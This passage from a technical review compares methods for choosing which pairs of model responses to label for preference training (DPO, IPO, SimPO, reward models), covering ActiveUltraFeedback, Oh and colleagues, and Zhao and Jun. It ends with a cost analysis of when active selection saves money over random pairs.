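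The result for reward models is less certain. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. DeltaUCB's 0.339 in the table is five standard deviations above its average in the repeat runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The reason may be that the team tuned the active methods separately for DPO and for reward models, and used the DPO settings in the repeat runs. The tuning also favored the active methods somewhat, because the team chose among up to 12 combinations of settings by their results on the same benchmarks, while random selection has no settings to tune. The gains after DPO held up better in the repeat runs, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

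The pattern was similar with three other collections of prompts. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs after DPO every time, by 0.047 to 0.068. Their reward models also beat those from random pairs in five of six comparisons. The exception was DRTS on Tülu 3's prompts, where it gained 0.348 and random pairs gained 0.360.

Changing the training method made more difference. The team also tried IPO and SimPO, two relatives of DPO that learn from the same kind of comparisons but use different loss functions:

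| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, random pairs nearly matched selected pairs, and the remaining difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Random pairs with SimPO also beat DRTS with DPO, but only because of AlpacaEval 2. A team disappointed with random pairs should therefore try another loss function before building a selection system, since changing the loss requires no new labels.

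The gains also depend on having bad responses to choose from. Limiting DRTS to the 15 largest models cut the gain after DPO from 0.112 to 0.017, less than random pairs achieved with all 30 models. The 15 smallest models gave a gain of 0.073. Using only the five largest and five smallest gave 0.090, so dropping the 20 models in between preserves most of the benefit.

### Selecting among one model's responses

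Oh and colleagues tested active selection where every candidate response came from the policy being trained. They compared the entropy-and-margin method described earlier with random pairs for four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. In each experiment, they used 10,000 examples and reported the average of three training runs.

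The labels came from three reward models and from the GPT-5 family. The same judge then measured how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the model it started from. Over the 27 combinations of model, prompts and judge, active selection had the higher win rate in only ten:

| Source of the labels | Combinations | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model | 9 | 2 |
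| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 5 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. However, random pairs won all six comparisons with GPT-5 models as judges, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5 labels on UltraFeedback prompts, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting point 54.7% of the time when trained on random pairs and 49.0% when trained on selected ones, which is no measurable improvement.

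A possible reason is that the policy already ranks the selected pairs confidently, so training on them may hardly change it. This would be similar to training with a lower learning rate and could also explain some of the side effects. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as the judge, policies trained on selected pairs had lower win rates but did slightly better on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training on random pairs with a lower learning rate would test this explanation by showing whether it also lowers win rates and slightly improves test scores.

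A method can achieve a high win rate with the weaker judges while ruining the model. In one run with Beaver's labels, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter and shorter until all 16 of its sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

Gemma-2B also produced the study's most favorable result for active selection. On harmlessness prompts with Beaver's labels, training on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on the seven tests by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. Two runs with almost no loss and one that lost about 28 points would produce these figures. Training on selected pairs left accuracy unchanged. The result with DeBERTa's labels was similar. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models.

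That protection didn't extend to UltraFeedback prompts, where each selection method had three combinations of model and judge in which average accuracy fell by more than 9 points. Gemma-2B with Skywork's labels did equally badly with both methods. So active selection doesn't reliably prevent collapse, and a team would do better to monitor response length and test scores during training.

One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only this one active method, so their results don't rule out better ones.

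### Near ties and human labels

Zhao and Jun favor near ties and tested their approach on human labels. Their simpler algorithm estimates the reward gap for every pair, along with a margin of error, and selects the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

This is how much the range of plausible gaps would have to shrink to exclude zero. For the two gaps compared earlier, 0.2 ± 0.5 and 2.0 ± 1.5, the values are 0.3 and −0.5, so the algorithm picks the first. The algorithm doesn't always pick the closest pair. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.1 has a value of −0.1 because the winner is already known, while a gap of 1.0 ± 2.0 has a value of 1.0 and would be picked before the other three.

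A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why this could save labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a label on one provides no information about the others. The reward gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. As calculated earlier, the close pair needs about 100 times as many labels as any other, so if each of the others needs one unit of labeling, the close pair needs about 100. A method that only reduces uncertainty labels all the pairs about equally until the close one is settled, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 units. The new algorithm stops labeling a pair once the winner is clear, so it needs only 99 + 100 = 199.

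For the main test, Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They hid the human labels and let each method choose 50 at a time to reveal. The reward model was a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets, accuracy on held-out labels was higher with their algorithm than with random selection or four other active methods.

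Two of those methods help explain why. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving because, according to the paper, it doesn't use the labels it has collected. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap and ignores the margin of error, started slowly and caught up later. Early estimates of the gap are poor, so it makes sense to explore widely at first and concentrate on close pairs afterward, as the new algorithm does.

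The reward models were also useful for choosing responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two much larger reward models scored the picks. On average, both scored the picks from the new algorithm's reward model higher than those from each of the five alternatives, although the margins of error for some of the differences included zero.

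Choosing near ties to label can work worse than choosing pairs at random. Zhao and Jun tested selection methods on artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all tested nearly the same thing. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the hard pairs, learned little about the easy ones, and did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun's own method did best, but for this experiment they used a more elaborate version that plans the whole allocation of labels.

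This test trained only the linear layer, so the features stayed fixed. When a team trains the whole reward model, the features change, which could make the margins of error much less reliable. Gleave and Irving's failure with human labels shows how much the results depend on those estimates.

### Why the results differ

The source of the candidates is probably the main reason active selection succeeded in ActiveUltraFeedback and failed for Oh and colleagues. Responses from models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters vary widely in quality, and a good method can widen the average gap from 1 point to nearly 3. Responses sampled from one policy are much more alike. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models removed most of its benefit. If a team needs a policy's own responses, as is often the case for the reasons given earlier, those responses may differ too little for a selection method to help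 much.

Both studies selected pairs with wide margins, but they measured the margins differently, so their results don't show that wide quality gaps help in one study and hurt in the other. Oh and colleagues used the policy's implicit reward, which reflects only what the policy has learned during training. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a reward model already trained on many comparisons. A wide margin in their study usually meant a real difference in quality, as the judge's ratings confirm. No similar ratings exist for the pairs selected with the implicit reward, so those pairs may not have had wide quality gaps.

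The prompts differed too. ActiveUltraFeedback labeled one pair for every prompt, so all its methods covered the same subjects, while the entropy filter dropped some prompts. An experiment that used DRTS to choose among one policy's responses, without dropping any prompts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the candidates.

The results also depend on whether the team trains a policy or a reward model. A policy trained with DPO benefits from a clear contrast between the two responses. A reward model has to judge all sorts of pairs, and in ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs were nearly as good as the best active methods for training one.

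The results on near ties still conflict. Near ties helped Zhao and Jun train a reward model, but double Thompson sampling also selected pairs with similar ratings, and its reward model did worse than one trained on random pairs. The results may differ because of the tests. Zhao and Jun tested their reward models on ordinary pairs from the same dataset, many of them close, whereas RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick correct answers out of several wrong ones. Another possible reason is that double Thompson sampling gave its reward model almost no bad responses to learn from, while Zhao and Jun's algorithm selects close pairs at every level of quality.

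Finally, the choice of judge affects the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. Melikidze and colleagues considered labeling their pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge they eventually used. But in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse. A selection method that works with one judge may therefore fail with another, and results from model judges are only a rough guide to results with human judges. Of the language model tests described here, only those by Gleave and Irving and by Zhao and Jun used human labels, and they reached opposite conclusions.

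### When selection pays for itself

Whether selection is worthwhile depends on the price of a label as well as the number of labels saved. Let

- c = the cost of one label
- g = the extra computing cost of selecting one pair
- F = the fixed cost of building and maintaining the selection system
- Nᵣ = the number of random labels needed to reach a given quality
- Nₐ = the number of selected labels needed to reach the same quality

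Active selection saves money if

c × Nᵣ > (c + g) × Nₐ + F

If the fixed cost is small enough to ignore, selection has to save more than this share of the labels:

g / (c + g)

ActiveUltraFeedback provides a realistic value for g. Generating 30 responses to each of the 60,000 prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, or about 40 GPU-hours if generating them takes an average amount of compute. The extra work is therefore 592 GPU-hours, which costs $1,776 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, or about 3 cents per pair.

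For human labels, 3 cents is almost nothing. At the $5.64 per comparison that Lambert estimates for Llama 2, selection would only have to save one label in 190 to cover its computing costs. The fixed cost matters much more. Suppose the system takes $50,000 of engineers' time, and a team would otherwise buy 60,000 random labels for $338,400:

| Selected labels needed | Total cost with selection | Result |
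|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $106,700 | Saves $231,700 |
| 40,000 | $276,800 | Saves $61,600 |
| 60,000 | $390,200 | Loses $51,800 |

The first two rows use ActiveUltraFeedback's results for DPO and for reward models. The last row assumes that selection has no benefit, as Oh and colleagues found in most of their experiments. The team breaks even at about 50,900 selected labels, a saving of 15%. A project with only 5,000 labels would spend $28,200 on them in total, so no method could save enough to recover $50,000.

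If a model does the judging, labeling two responses per prompt would take about 40 GPU-hours for the whole dataset, or 0.2 cents per pair. Selection would then have to save 94% of the labels to break even, and the best result in ActiveUltraFeedback, 10,000 labels instead of 60,000, saves only 83%. Generating, selecting and judging those 10,000 pairs would take about 112 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 60,000 random pairs. This comparison leaves out the time saved by training on a smaller dataset. A smaller pool of models would help, but keeping the five largest and five smallest would cut the cost by less than two-thirds, because large models are the most expensive to run.

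Cheap human labels have a similar effect. In 2017, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, because computing already cost about as much as non-expert feedback. Reducing the number of labels saves much more when an expert spends 20 minutes comparing two medical answers.

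The 20-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds 172 seconds of GPU time per cycle, which would cost about 14 cents at the same assumed price. Paying people to wait could cost far more. If 30 labelers earning $25 an hour have nothing to do for those 172 seconds, the team pays them $36. That is 56 cents per label in a batch of 64, and selection has to save 9% of the labels to make up for it. A team can avoid most of this cost by selecting the next batch while labelers work on the current one, though the selection then can't use their latest labels.

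The number of labels that selection saves is the hardest figure to know in advance, and a small pilot is the only reliable way to estimate it. A team could label 2,000 random pairs and 1,000 selected ones from the same set of prompts, then train models on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the random labels and on all of the selected ones. If the model trained on 1,000 selected labels does as well as the one trained on 2,000 random labels, selection halves the number of labels needed. The test set should consist of other random pairs, because a model trained on pairs with wide gaps between responses will look too good when tested on similar pairs. At $5.64 per label, the pilot costs about $17,000 plus the cost of the test set, and the team can still use all the training labels afterward.
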